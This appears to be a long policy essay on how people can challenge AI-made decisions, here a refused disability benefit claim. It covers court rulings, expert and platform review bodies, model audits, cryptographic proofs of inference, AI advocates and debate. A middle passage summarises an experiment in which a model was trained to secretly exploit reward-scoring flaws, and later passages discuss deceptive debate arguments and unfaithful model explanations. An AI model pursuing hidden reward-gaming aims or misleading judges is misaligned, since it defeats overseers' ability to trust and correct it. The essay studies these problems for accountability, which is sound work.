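American courts have disagreed about how much a person must be able to check when an algorithm contributes to a decision about him. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The developer kept the formula secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program calculated it.

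In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a risk score produced by a program with a secret formula. The court reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records the program used, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine a sentence. It also required written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score relies on data about groups, that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

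The following year, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered software that scored teachers by their pupils' test results. The school district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss, but the company that calculated them kept its method secret. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. Mistakes were also hard to fix, since recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. He rejected the argument that the scoring system was too irrational to be lawful, but let the due process claim go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that the teachers could not verify.

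The rulings conflict less than they first seem to. Loomis's score was one consideration among several, while in Texas a low score could be the main reason for dismissing a teacher. The Texas judge also made no final decision in the teachers' favour. But the courts disagreed about verification. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the inputs, while the Texas court thought the teachers also needed some way to check the calculation.

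The Wisconsin standard would give the claimant her 600-page file and a warning about the model, which might be enough for her to find another patient's scan. The Texas standard would also require an independent rerun. That is technically easy with a frontier model, but a second refusal would show only that the department had reported the model's output correctly. Recalculation could check the teachers' scores because the company's formula defined a correct value, but it cannot settle whether the model's judgment of the claimant's health is right, which is what she wants to know.

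### What a model lacks that an expert has

A doctor who gives careless evidence may lose her licence or have to pay damages, but these penalties can't be applied to a model. Lawmakers could make the department that uses the model or its developer liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wrongly refused benefit. A national law could add compensation for wrong refusals, but someone would still have to identify them. If liability depended on negligence, the developer could also argue that no competent company would have built a better model. Until 2011, English courts protected expert witnesses from negligence claims by their own clients and still relied on their evidence, so the threat of a lawsuit may matter less than it seems.

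Cross-examination is easier to replace, and in some ways to improve. Furman reports the committee's concern that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, and the draft note suggests warning jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. But the claimant's lawyer could ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one fact each time, with no memory carried over between runs, which is impossible with a human witness. If the model refused her claim under one surname and approved it under another, the lawyer would have found a difference in treatment that a doctor could easily have hidden.

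The lawyer would have more trouble with the question "why?", because a model's explanation may have little connection with what produced the refusal. A doctor's answer may also be untrue, but she gives it under oath, and it must fit her notes, earlier testimony and publications. Even with human officials, American courts don't usually investigate private thoughts. They judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, and don't let it defend a decision with new ones later. That rule could stop the department from asking its model for a better justification after every successful objection.

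An opposing expert with the same training is the hardest safeguard to replace. Judges can leave most of the science to experts because the other side can hire someone who understands it equally well and wants to find mistakes. If the model is better than any doctor the claimant can hire, her expert may object to a correct inference or miss a wrong one. She could use another company's model to look for errors in the refusal, but leading models often make the same mistakes. Specialists who examine her in person, as the department's panels do, would be better at finding them, but few claimants could pay for this.

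## Review by expert bodies and auditors on a person's behalf

If the claimant can't pay for specialists to examine her, a public body could arrange an examination. She would send the body a complaint and any new evidence. The body would obtain the department's records, including material she can't see, such as the instructions given to the model. Its experts would examine the case and rule on whether the refusal stands. If she has good reason to trust the experts, she could rely on their ruling without following the reasoning, much as patients rely on blood tests.

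### Information that only an authority may see

Under the second ruling in CK's case, a company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is close to the first half of the procedure. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests on each side case by case, and a member state can't decide the result in advance. The decision should not normally leave the person without any information.

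The authority is well placed to do this. Under the GDPR it can demand all the information it needs from a deployer and from any company that processes data for the deployer. The authority's staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court hearing a request like CK's might use a similar arrangement.

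But the ruling is about access. An authority could decide that CK may see only a summary of the formula without checking whether the company had scored her correctly. A body that reviews decisions on people's behalf also needs the power to judge those decisions themselves.

### Lawyers who cannot consult their clients

British courts have a more adversarial way of handling secret evidence. Since 1997, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates have represented people in hearings that those people and their own lawyers may not attend, for example when the government wants to deport someone as a danger to national security. The advocate can argue that the secret evidence is unreliable or that the government should disclose more of it, but after seeing it she generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. If an informant claims that the person met a bomb-maker in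 Leeds on 4 March, for example, she can't ask him where he was that day, even though he may have been in hospital.

In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords partly fixed this defect. It held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews, must be told enough about the allegations against them to give their special advocates effective instructions.

The defect would be less serious in the benefit claimant's case, because the secrets are about the model, not her life. An expert who had read the model's chain of thought could ask her how far she walks without revealing anything useful to a rival company. The review body could therefore let her speak to its experts throughout the review and tell her the main facts that counted against her.

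### Doctors who review insurance denials

California's independent medical review comes closest to what the claimant needs, because doctors decide the medical question afresh and their ruling binds the insurer. People can use it when a health insurer refuses to cover a treatment it considers unnecessary or experimental. They normally complain to the insurer first, then apply for free to the state regulator, which assigns the case to an outside organization.

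The California Department of Managed Health Care resolved 3,477 of these cases in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Reviewers overturned 51% of the denials and upheld 27%, and insurers reversed the other 22% themselves. An insurer that loses has five working days to authorise the treatment. The department fined one insurer, Anthem Blue Cross, $690,000 for paying late after such rulings.

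The reviews are fairly cheap. *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (Mapile, 2025) lists the standard fees from January 2026 as $726 for one reviewer and $2,607 for the three who assess an experimental treatment. At those prices, the 9,200 appeals in the earlier example would cost between $6.7 million and $24 million. Reviews that involve reading 600 pages or examining claimants in person would probably cost more. Few people use the system. The largest insurers had 1.39 resolved reviews per 10,000 members.

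A reversal rate doesn't show how often reviewers were right, so a high rate doesn't show that they are good. Maximus, the company whose fees Mapile lists, also reviews treatment denials for injured workers in California. It issued 152,351 rulings in 2025 and overturned only 10.2% of denials, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). Reviewers there rely mainly on official treatment guidelines, and the much larger number of applications may include more weak cases.

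Comparing insurers under the same procedure is more informative. In 2024 reviewers overturned 59% of the Blue Shield of California denials they reviewed, but only 24% of Kaiser Permanente's. The people who appeal may differ between insurers, but a gap that large would give the regulator a reason to examine how Blue Shield makes its decisions.

### Disputes with online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users a weaker form of review. Under Article 21, they can take a dispute over a post or account to a certified private body, which checks whether the platform decided correctly. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

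Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one of these bodies works. A user fills in a short form, the centre asks the platform for the disputed material, and its staff compare the material with the platform's own rules. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and made over 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the platform had not supplied the material and the centre found for the user by default. When its staff could review the material, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, but they could review far more in some kinds of dispute than in others:

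| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the material | Platform overruled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspended accounts | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed posts | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported posts left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

If the decisions were binding, the risk of losing by default would give platforms a strong incentive to hand over the material, but a platform can ignore both the request and the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's handling of disputed content ended up in line with the decisions of another body, User Rights, almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, although reporting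 the low figure for Meta doesn't serve that interest.

These bodies also review very few of the disputed decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Stieffatre reports that outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. A benefits department could likewise correct many more mistakes by reconsidering refusals itself and having an outside body review the cases it gets wrong twice.

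### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must obey the rulings of its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review selected decisions about content on its platforms. According to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, the company promised the Board in 2024 at least $30 million a year for three years. Even if the Board decided 100 cases a year, its funding would come to at least $300,000 a case, although the money also pays for its policy work.

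At that price, the Board can't review everyone's case, but it can use one case to press for changes that affect many people. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 decision about an account used to threaten a journalist, in which the Board raises wider concerns about how Meta disables accounts. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. A similar board for benefits might hear a few difficult claims and recommend, for example, that the department test its model on people with several illnesses.

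### Audits of the whole system

An audit examines how a system treats people in general and doesn't decide whether one refusal was wrong, but its findings can help someone challenge a decision. If the model misjudged 5% of claims overall but auditors found that it misjudged 20% of those involving the claimant's three illnesses, a reviewer would have much more reason to doubt the refusal of her claim.

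What auditors can find depends on their access. If they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, they can measure its error rate on cases with known answers and check whether changing a surname changes the result. They may miss a fault that appears only in circumstances they didn't think to test. With the model's weights, they can also examine its internal activity and search more systematically for inputs that make it fail. Training records could show that the model learned from past decisions that were biased, or that it had already seen the test cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model.

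In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it, but the team that could only query the model did not. The experiment involved only one model, with an aim that researchers had planted. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

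The claimant would also need access to the findings. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. Even a published summary gives only selection rates for groups. An audit law would help affected people more if it required auditors to send their full findings to the body that hears individual complaints.

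Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one that decided people's claims. They could keep a copy and rerun some real cases on it, or the department could use cryptographic proofs that don't depend on trusting an auditor.

### Experts who are less accurate than the system

Delegated review must meet the same break-even condition as review inside the department, and having a doctor read the claimant's file for $726 may not meet it. Specialists who examine people in person are more reliable but more expensive, so the review body would have to choose which claimants to have examined.

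The body could use independent models to help it choose which claimants to send to specialists. Suppose it tests three models from companies unconnected to the department's supplier on claims that specialists have already decided, then runs the claimant's file through them. If any of the models would award the benefit, the body sends her to the specialists. Otherwise, unless she has new evidence, a doctor checks only that the records are complete and belong to her.

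Because leading models often make the same mistakes, the body should also examine a random sample of the claimants whom all the models would refuse. If its specialists examined 500 of them and found that 15 qualified, the body would know that about 3% of the unanimous refusals were wrong. It could then decide whether that rate was low enough to leave the rest unexamined. Over several years it would probably also see far more people with the claimant's three illnesses than the ten in the department's own tests.

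### Who appoints and pays the reviewers

Most of these bodies get their money from the industry they judge. Levies on health insurers fund California's regulator. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and was then to rely on fees charged to platforms for each case. Meta funds the Oversight Board and, according to Social Media Today, considered abandoning it before providing another $13 million to keep it running through 2028. A board in that position might treat Meta leniently, although it sharply criticised the company in April 2025 for hastily ending its American fact-checking programme.

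Who chooses the reviewer may matter more than who pays. An auditor has a reason to please the deployer if the deployer chose it. Under Article 21, the user chooses the body and the platform pays even when it wins, so the body may be tempted to favour users to attract more cases. California avoids both problems fairly well because the regulator assigns the cases and the reviewing company charges the same fee whichever side wins.

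There is good evidence that such rules matter, though it comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Auditors in this group reported much more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several rules together, so they couldn't say how much each one contributed.

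A regulator could apply the same rules to AI auditors, but repeating the measurements would be harder because checking a disability decision may require another medical examination.

### Giving the person a voice

The review body could reverse the refusal of the claimant's claim without anyone listening to her. That would correct the error without showing her the respect of a reply. Not listening to her would also be risky, because she may know things the file doesn't show, such as that she walks a mile only on her best days. The body should let her respond to the main facts against her before it rules, and its ruling should address her arguments.

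Expert reviewers have an advantage over the model if they examine the claimant and decide the medical question themselves, because they can then give her their own reasons. Eder and colleagues point out that a well-reasoned decision also helps people judge whether to go to court. But if the body upheld the refusal of her claim only because three more models agreed with the first, it would have no reasons of its own to give her.

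## Cryptographic proof that the rules were followed

A favourable audit of the department's model would mean little to the claimant if the department could have used a different model on her file. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for a decision-maker to prove that it followed rules it had fixed beforehand, without revealing those rules. They call the goal of applying one fixed, announced procedure to everyone in the same way procedural regularity.

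Their proposal is meant to guarantee four things. The decision-maker uses the same policy for every decision. It settles and records that policy before it knows whom it will decide about. Each decision can be reproduced from the policy and the inputs. And if a decision depends on chance, no interested party controls the random numbers.

Publishing the source code wouldn't guarantee all this, because even if the department put its whole system online, the claimant couldn't tell whether it had used that system on her file.

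### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment lets the department prove later that it hasn't changed a file, without making the file public. A program turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. The program also mixes in a long random number so that outsiders can't test guesses about the file's contents. The department publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file and the random number. If it later has to show both to a court, the court can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

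A dishonest department could publish the fingerprint of a meaningless file, or claim to have lost the real one. A court could then assume the worst, but it still wouldn't know what the department had done. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna can always tell whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers her friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

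Proofs about neural networks also rely on random questions that a cheat could almost never answer correctly. A network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The department doesn't have to answer the questions live, because its program can derive them from a fingerprint of the proof so far, which the department can't feasibly manipulate in its own favour. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

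### From the commitment to the checked proof

Language models often choose their words partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines all those choices. If the model would refuse the claimant in 30 runs out of 100, a department that could pick the seed would get a refusal after three or four attempts on average. The procedure has to prevent this:

1. In March, the department publishes commitment A, which covers the model's weights, its instructions and the rules for turning its output into a decision. It also commits to a list of secret random numbers, one for each future claim.
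2. In May, the claimant applies. The department assembles her file, computes commitment B and gives her both. Only then does she send a random number of her own, which the department combines with the next number on its list to make the seed.
3. The model processes the file with this seed and outputs a refusal, C.
4. The department's software generates a proof that the procedure in A, applied to the file in B with this seed, gives C.
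5. The claimant's adviser runs a checking program on the proof, using the version of A that the department published in March. The program accepts or rejects the proof.

The order of events in May matters because if the department knew the claimant's number before it committed to her file, it could shuffle the pages until the model refused her. Every claimant must also check against the same published A. Otherwise the department could keep a second, stricter model with its own commitment and still give everyone a valid proof.

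If the program accepts the proof, the claimant knows that the model and instructions from March produced this refusal from this file, and that nobody has altered any of them since. The proof doesn't show whether the model is accurate or fair, whether its instructions are lawful, or whether the documents in her file are true.

### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

Suppose a clerk put another patient's lung test on page 212 of the file. That test shows healthy lungs, while the claimant's own test would have shown severe damage. The model outputs a refusal, although it would have awarded the benefit if the file had contained the right test. The proof is still valid, because the procedure in A gives a refusal when applied to the file in B.

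Such a proof could even hurt the claimant if the department's letter called the refusal "mathematically verified". But the commitment to her file helps her, because the department can't quietly replace page 212 or deny that the model read it. Once she shows that the test isn't hers, the department can correct the file, run the same procedure again and prove the new result. The second proof would show that she got her award under the same rules as everyone else.

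### The cost of a proof

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, using an input of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). One pass produces only one new token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens this way would take 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole text at once.

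Proofs require a lot of computing resources, partly because they use exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, which takes far more memory than the model itself. The table compares zkLLM with two systems from 2026, each running on one graphics processor (GPU). The chips differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

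| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | A few seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué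 modelo de IA escribió* (2026), while FlashProve takes about 9 seconds.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete reply, including the random choices, but the proof isn't zero-knowledge, so a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A department that decides 200,000 claims a year would reach that number in about five weeks. The start-up Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, with proofs of under 9 MB. However, Xia and colleagues note that these figures come from a company blog post, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code.

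None of these systems could yet prove the refusal in the claimant's case. At 500 tokens a page, her file has about 300,000 tokens. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens, or about two pages, and Solberg's longest test covered 33 pages. Part of the work grows with the square of the length. Allowing for that, Solberg's timings suggest a proof for the whole file would take about 19 hours on one GPU and cost about $50 at the paper's GPU price. This is a crude extrapolation for a model much smaller than Maverick, which itself dates from 2025. But $50 is far less than the $726 that California's insurance reviews cost for one doctor, so price may not be the main obstacle for long.

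The checking software can also have mistakes. FlashProve comes with two checking programs, a slow one that its developers verified with mathematical tools and a fast one for everyday use. The two programs have agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

### Outputs that vary between runs

Running the same model twice on the same file can give different answers, even with the same seed. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order often depends on how many other requests a server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may change. In one experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 identical requests to a model produced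 80 different outputs, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice.

An auditor who reruns the claimant's file and gets an award therefore hasn't shown that the department cheated, and a department that did cheat could blame rounding. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by rerunning the model with the original seed. More than 98% of the tokens then match, which leaves a dishonest provider little room to cheat. After about 300 tokens, their method can detect a provider that secretly uses a heavily compressed version of the model. But in a borderline claim, "refuse" and "award" could be nearly tied, and it would be hard to tell whether rounding had decided the result or an official was always picking "refuse".

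Sable and FlashProve avoid rounding differences by converting the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, but the converted model doesn't behave quite like the original. On one standard text collection, Sable's version predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The conversion had less effect on two other models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position.

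The department would therefore have to decide claims with the whole-number version of the model from the start, because it couldn't use the ordinary model and add proofs afterwards. Its specialist panels would have to measure the whole-number version's error rate.

### Cheaper checks

Some AI chips can attest to the software they run by signing a statement of the software's fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. This is much faster than a full proof, but people have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its secure hardware guarantees. That is a serious gap if the department or its supplier keeps the chips in its own building, because the party the check should restrain would then have physical access to them.

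*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, which checks only a random part of the computation. The server commits to every intermediate value. The checker then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and verifies the arithmetic along it. This cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The method reliably exposed models that behaved very differently from the promised one, but it does not guarantee that every step was correct, and it reveals some information about the model.

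*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) takes a similar approach with whole layers of the network and includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If an official tampers with one of 80 layers and the checker examines 8 at random, the chance of catching him is 10%. If he does this in 44 cases, the chance of catching him at least once is 99%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a department that cheats routinely, but it would probably miss an official who tampers once to help a friend.

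A third party could also rerun the whole decision. This takes little more computation than the original run, but the third party needs the weights and the claimant's file, and the claimant has to trust the third party. A review body with access to confidential records would be well suited to this. Alternatively, two independent companies could run the model with exactly reproducible arithmetic. If their answers differ, a referee can find the first step on which they disagree and check only that step. Finding it among a billion steps takes about 30 questions. The referee gets the right answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest.

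### Proofs of fairness and other properties

A department can also prove how well its model performs across a set of cases. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for a committed model, using inputs that an auditor chose. The department's specialists could choose test cases, and the department could prove how its model decided them without handing over the weights. The shared fingerprint would link the resulting error rate to the model that refused the claimant. This would prevent what Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on everyone else.

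Researchers have also built proofs of fairness measures. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) did this for simple networks. *FairZK* (2025) uses only the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs. It reports a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, while Maverick has about 8,500 times as many.

A proof of fairness is only as good as the measure and the data behind it. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the model's owner commits to a data set and proves that the model is fair on that data. An owner who chooses the data could pick people whom the model treats well. Fairness measures can also conflict. If 60% of one group and 40% of another qualify for a benefit, a perfectly accurate model will approve the two groups at different rates and fail a test that requires equal approval rates.

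Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were changed, or that a policy uses certain inputs only for certain purposes. This works well when gender is one entry on a form, but clues to the claimant's ethnicity are scattered through her file. The department could prove that it ran a fixed program to remove such clues before the model read the file, but not that the program caught all of them. It could also prove that the model would still refuse her under a different surname, but this would show only that this one change made no difference.

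### How much procedural regularity is worth

A department can apply a bad rule perfectly, and Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. Every debt notice from Australia's Robodebt scheme could have come with a valid proof that the system had averaged the person's income as planned. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) opens with a passage from Kafka about people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people believe that the nobles administer the laws scrupulously, but still find it painful to live under secret laws.

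Still, a proof rules out some serious abuses. An official couldn't run a more generous model for a friend, managers couldn't secretly make the instructions stricter in December to save money, and a supplier couldn't switch to a cheaper model unnoticed. Unintended changes happen too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's own service that made its models' output noticeably worse and went undetected for weeks.

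People can check for all this without understanding the model or knowing any medicine, so the check works just as well for a model that outperforms every doctor. Human officials can't offer anything comparable. A doctor, for example, couldn't prove that she applied the same standard on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning. A post on the LSE blog points out that people can inspect computerised decisions in ways they can't inspect human ones.

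The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* suggests explanations for important decisions by simple algorithms, and lists proof of procedural regularity among the possible requirements for complex ones. If the department could offer such a proof instead of an explanation, the claimant would be worse off. She would be sure that the department had treated her like everyone else, but would have no new reason to think it was wrong to refuse her claim.

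The department could also hide an unfair rule inside the commitment. Kroll and colleagues warn that a rule can single out one person without naming her, for example by giving extra weight to a certain postcode, gender and birth month. If the department put such a rule in the model's instructions before March, every proof would still be valid. Someone independent therefore has to open the commitment and read the instructions. That is much easier than understanding the weights, because the instructions are in ordinary language.

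## AI systems that argue for the affected person

Cryptographic proof can show that the refusal came from a particular file and model, but somebody still has to notice that page 212 belongs to another patient. An AI advocate, a system that works for the affected person, could do this cheaply. It would read all 600 pages, ask the claimant about anything odd and compare the file with the benefit rules. With what-if access to the model, it could also rerun the claim without page 212. It would send its findings to an adjudicator, which might be a human reviewer, a tribunal or another AI system.

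An AI advocate has three jobs. The easiest is drafting an appeal from facts the claimant already has, and companies already sell software that does this. Finding the flaw in a decision is harder, especially if, in a medical case, the advocate has no more medical knowledge than the model that made the decision. The advocate must also persuade an adjudicator who can't check the whole argument, and the skills this takes can also make a bad argument persuasive.

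### Appeals against American health insurers

Most of the experience with appeal-writing software comes from American health insurance. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3%, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its published counts give 63%.

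Patients often do better when they dispute a refusal of prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The table adds 2024 figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and 2025 figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage is private insurance for people on Medicare, and Medicaid covers people with low incomes.

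| Type of denial | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| HealthCare.gov, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov, prior authorization, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

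The apparent drop to 67% may not be real, because the 2024 figure for Medicare Advantage includes partial successes, while the 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. Some denials are reversed only because the first request lacked a document, a gap that software can fill.

Medicare Advantage insurers must send every denial they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this requirement makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. If so, automatic outside review helps even patients who have no advocate.

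Claimable charges $50 to write an appeal against an insurance denial. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, the company limits its software to a curated collection of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and past appeals to stop it from inventing things. The software covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and the company reports that about three in four users get their denials reversed. Counterforce Health drafts appeal letters for free. Its appeals succeed more than 50% of the time, compared with 40% for appeals generally, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025).

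These figures don't show that the software helped. People who seek out an appeal tool may have stronger cases than those who don't, and three in four is no better than the Medicare Advantage average for 2024. A fair test would give the tool to a random half of the people who asked for it.

### Robot lawyers and the rules on legal practice

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed like a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its legal output. An order the agency finalised in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service matches a real lawyer. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations,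 according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The FTC's case was about advertising, but separate rules govern who may practise law. American states generally forbid unlicensed people from advising others on their particular legal position or representing them in court. Software that supplies forms and general information is usually allowed, but a program that tells the claimant which ground to argue is more likely to break these rules. England is more permissive, since it reserves only a few activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and speaking in court. Benefit systems are often more permissive too. The US Social Security Administration, for example, lets non-lawyers represent claimants.

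The appeal tools mostly avoid the problem because the patient sends the letter herself. The claimant could do the same, but sending it herself makes her responsible for whatever it says. If the software invents a medical study, it has no licence that can be revoked.

### The idea behind AI debate

Most research on the harder jobs goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In its proposal, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

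Suppose the department's system argues that the claimant can walk a mile. Her advocate replies that the only source is a three-year-old letter on page 310. The department's system can then produce a newer source or withdraw the claim. The judge has to check one date on one page, rather than read all 600 pages.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical result that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems far too long for the judge to work through alone. Similarly, a judge who wants to know which side is winning a complicated board game could not check every possible continuation, but could watch two perfect players finish the game, since each would pick their strongest moves.

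Unlike a board game, a dispute over a benefit claim doesn't end in a position that shows everyone who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that in some debates, such as one about which immigration policy is better for society, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Another problem is the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater might present a chain of 200 plausible steps, one of them false, and the honest debater may be sure that something is wrong without being able to say where. In a 2025 variant called prover-estimator debate, one system splits its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system only has to give sensible probabilities and doesn't need to find the false step, but the method's guarantee fails if the conclusion depends on tiny differences between those probabilities.

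### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but they saw the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

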